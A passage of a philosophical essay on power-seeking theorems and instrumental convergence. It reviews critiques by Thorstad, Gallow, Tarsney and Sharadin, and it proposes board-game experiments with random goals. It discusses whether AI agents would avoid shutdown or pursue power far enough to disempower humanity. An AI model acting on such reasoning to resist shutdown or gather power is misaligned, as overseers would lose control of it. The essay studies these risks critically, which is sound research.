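Even where the theorem's conditions hold, philosophers disagree about how much follows from it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates two claims within Bostrom's definition. Goal Realization says that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

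Matches between a mobility player and a player with no heuristic test only Goal Realization. The programmer makes the program keep more moves available, so its behaviour can't show whether other agents would choose to do so. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophic risk from AI needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Board games provide little evidence about that claim.

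Gallow addresses pursuit directly by imagining a rational agent with random desires that is offered a different prize each day. The agent can take that day's prize or wait, but it can take only one prize in total. With four prizes, this is the same as the choice between Stop and Branch, and the agent will usually wait. Gallow therefore agrees that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later.

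But he denies that this amounts to a preference for power or survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, even though it may die, because playing can lead to many more choices. Having more options can also have drawbacks, such as taking longer to choose or being resented by others who have fewer. And even if a preference makes an action more likely than its alternatives, the action can still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

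Gallow also finds a preference for actions that leave less to chance. In his illustration with three possible actions, the most predictable is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. To a player, an opponent whose replies are hard to predict resembles chance, so random goals might give the player some reason to restrict the opponent even if the opponent isn't hostile.

The most basic disagreement is over treating goals as random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about what that agent will do. He notes that he would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more criminal versions of him, but lengthening the list doesn't make it more likely that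 he would have become a criminal. Likewise, designers train AI systems towards particular goals, so the actions that most rearranged goals favour may be a poor guide to the goals those systems will have.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good goal, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That reply depends on how well designers specify goals in practice, which the theorem can't determine.

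Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the single state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either designers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or sensible agents would see that its states are much alike. In the second case, Thorstad argues, one can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

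Game designers could build a Dreamland too, by adding a closed corner of the board where a piece can move between fifty squares without affecting the result. A mobility player might send its piece there. The natural reply is to draw goals that give similar values to similar states, so that fifty idle positions count for little more than a single position. But then the theorem depends on someone's judgment about which states are similar, as well as on ignorance of the goal.

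*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of the claim. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose that position. If it also lets the agent improve on every result available from the other, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney concedes that these results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent would be willing to give something up or take some risk to gain power. The results are hard to apply because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others.

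Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices correctly for every kind of random goal. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent in position X can rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, while an agent in position Y can raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success from X | Chance of success from Y |
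|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers X, and one that is hard to please prefers Y. Reversing an agent's goal turns one kind into the other, so a program needs some information about its goal to choose between the positions, even if it can measure the available options perfectly.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of almost absolute power, since someone who can bring about nearly any outcome has little reason to want a different position. It should be less predictive in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Balanced board games are closer to the world of many rivals, so weak results for mobility in them would be little evidence about an agent without serious rivals. In competitive games, one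 side's gain in control is also the other's loss, but Tarsney notes that people can sometimes share power. For example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping the others suggested, they all have complete power over the order.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions a different step, the idea that a means "promotes" a goal. Sharadin argues that existing accounts of promotion, including the view that promoting a goal means making it more probable, don't support the alarming conclusions. A game experiment must at least state what it compares mobility with, because a player using mobility can win more often than one with no heuristic but less often than one that counts pieces.

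Turner has also become more cautious. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened the claim because one of the links between power and convergence was "a bit tautological", with both sides depending on the same variable, but still thought that tic-tac-toe was a strong conceptual argument. Turner later decided that optimal behaviour was a misleading model for AI, partly because a trained system need not adopt its training reward as its own goal, but still considered the theorems informative about agents that plan to bring about results they care about. A program searching a game tree for a win is such an agent, so this caution weakens the case for using games less than it weakens predictions about trained systems.

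### A better test

A closer test would keep a game's rules fixed and vary only its goal, as in Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example. Amazons on a small board would be a good choice because it has no captures and positions can't repeat. Repeating the test with several other sets of rules would show whether the result is specific to Amazons.

Researchers could generate the random goals in two ways. The method closest to the theorem gives every final position its own random payoff from 0 to 100, with the opponent receiving the rest. A program doesn't need to store these payoffs, because it can calculate a fixed, random-looking number from each board position. The other method gives similar positions similar payoffs. It might score final positions on who moved last, who controls more territory and whose pieces are nearer the centre, with a random positive or negative weight for each feature.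 Comparing the two methods would show how much mobility's success depends on treating every ending as a separate outcome, which is the issue Dreamland raises.

Each goal should be tested along with its reverse. In the four-ending example, an agent that makes its own choices does better with Stop only if ending a is the best. Under the reversed goal, Stop is better only if ending a was originally the worst. Ending a can't be both, so Branch is better for at least one goal in every pair. Against a hostile opponent, the same reasoning shows that Branch is better for at most one. Results from reversed pairs could therefore distinguish options that the player controls from options that the opponent controls.

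Ties also need a separate count. If each of the four endings is simply a win or a loss, there are 16 possible goals:

| Who chooses at the junction | Goals that favour Branch | Goals that favour Stop | Goals that favour neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| A hostile opponent | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Keeping more options open clearly helps or hurts for half the goals and makes no difference for the rest. An average win rate would mix these cases together, so the test should report the share of goals for which mobility helps, harms or makes no clear difference. With 400 matches per goal, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so the test could usually detect a difference of ten points but not one of two or three.

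For each goal, players using mobility, inverse mobility and relative mobility would each face a null player that searches to the same depth and chooses at random between positions it scores equally. They should search two, four and six moves ahead and, on a board small enough to allow it, to the end of the game. Repeating the matches against an opponent that moves at random would show how much the opponent's resistance matters. The small examples above suggest that a player's own mobility should help most against the random opponent, and relative mobility should do better against a strong one.

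Mobility can't improve on a search that reaches every ending, because the null player then plays perfectly too. If mobility's advantage shrinks as the search gets deeper, it was probably making up for limited lookahead. The theorem concerns the best course of action, so that result wouldn't count against it. To test the theorem, researchers would record how many moves perfect players had available and compare the moves they chose with the legal moves they rejected.

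Goal Pursuit needs a further experiment, in which programs learn to play for each of the random goals with no reward for mobility. Researchers could then check whether the trained programs choose positions with more moves for themselves, or fewer for the opponent, than they did before training. The trained programs should also play for goals that reward having few moves, to check that any preference for mobility comes from the goal and not from the learning method.
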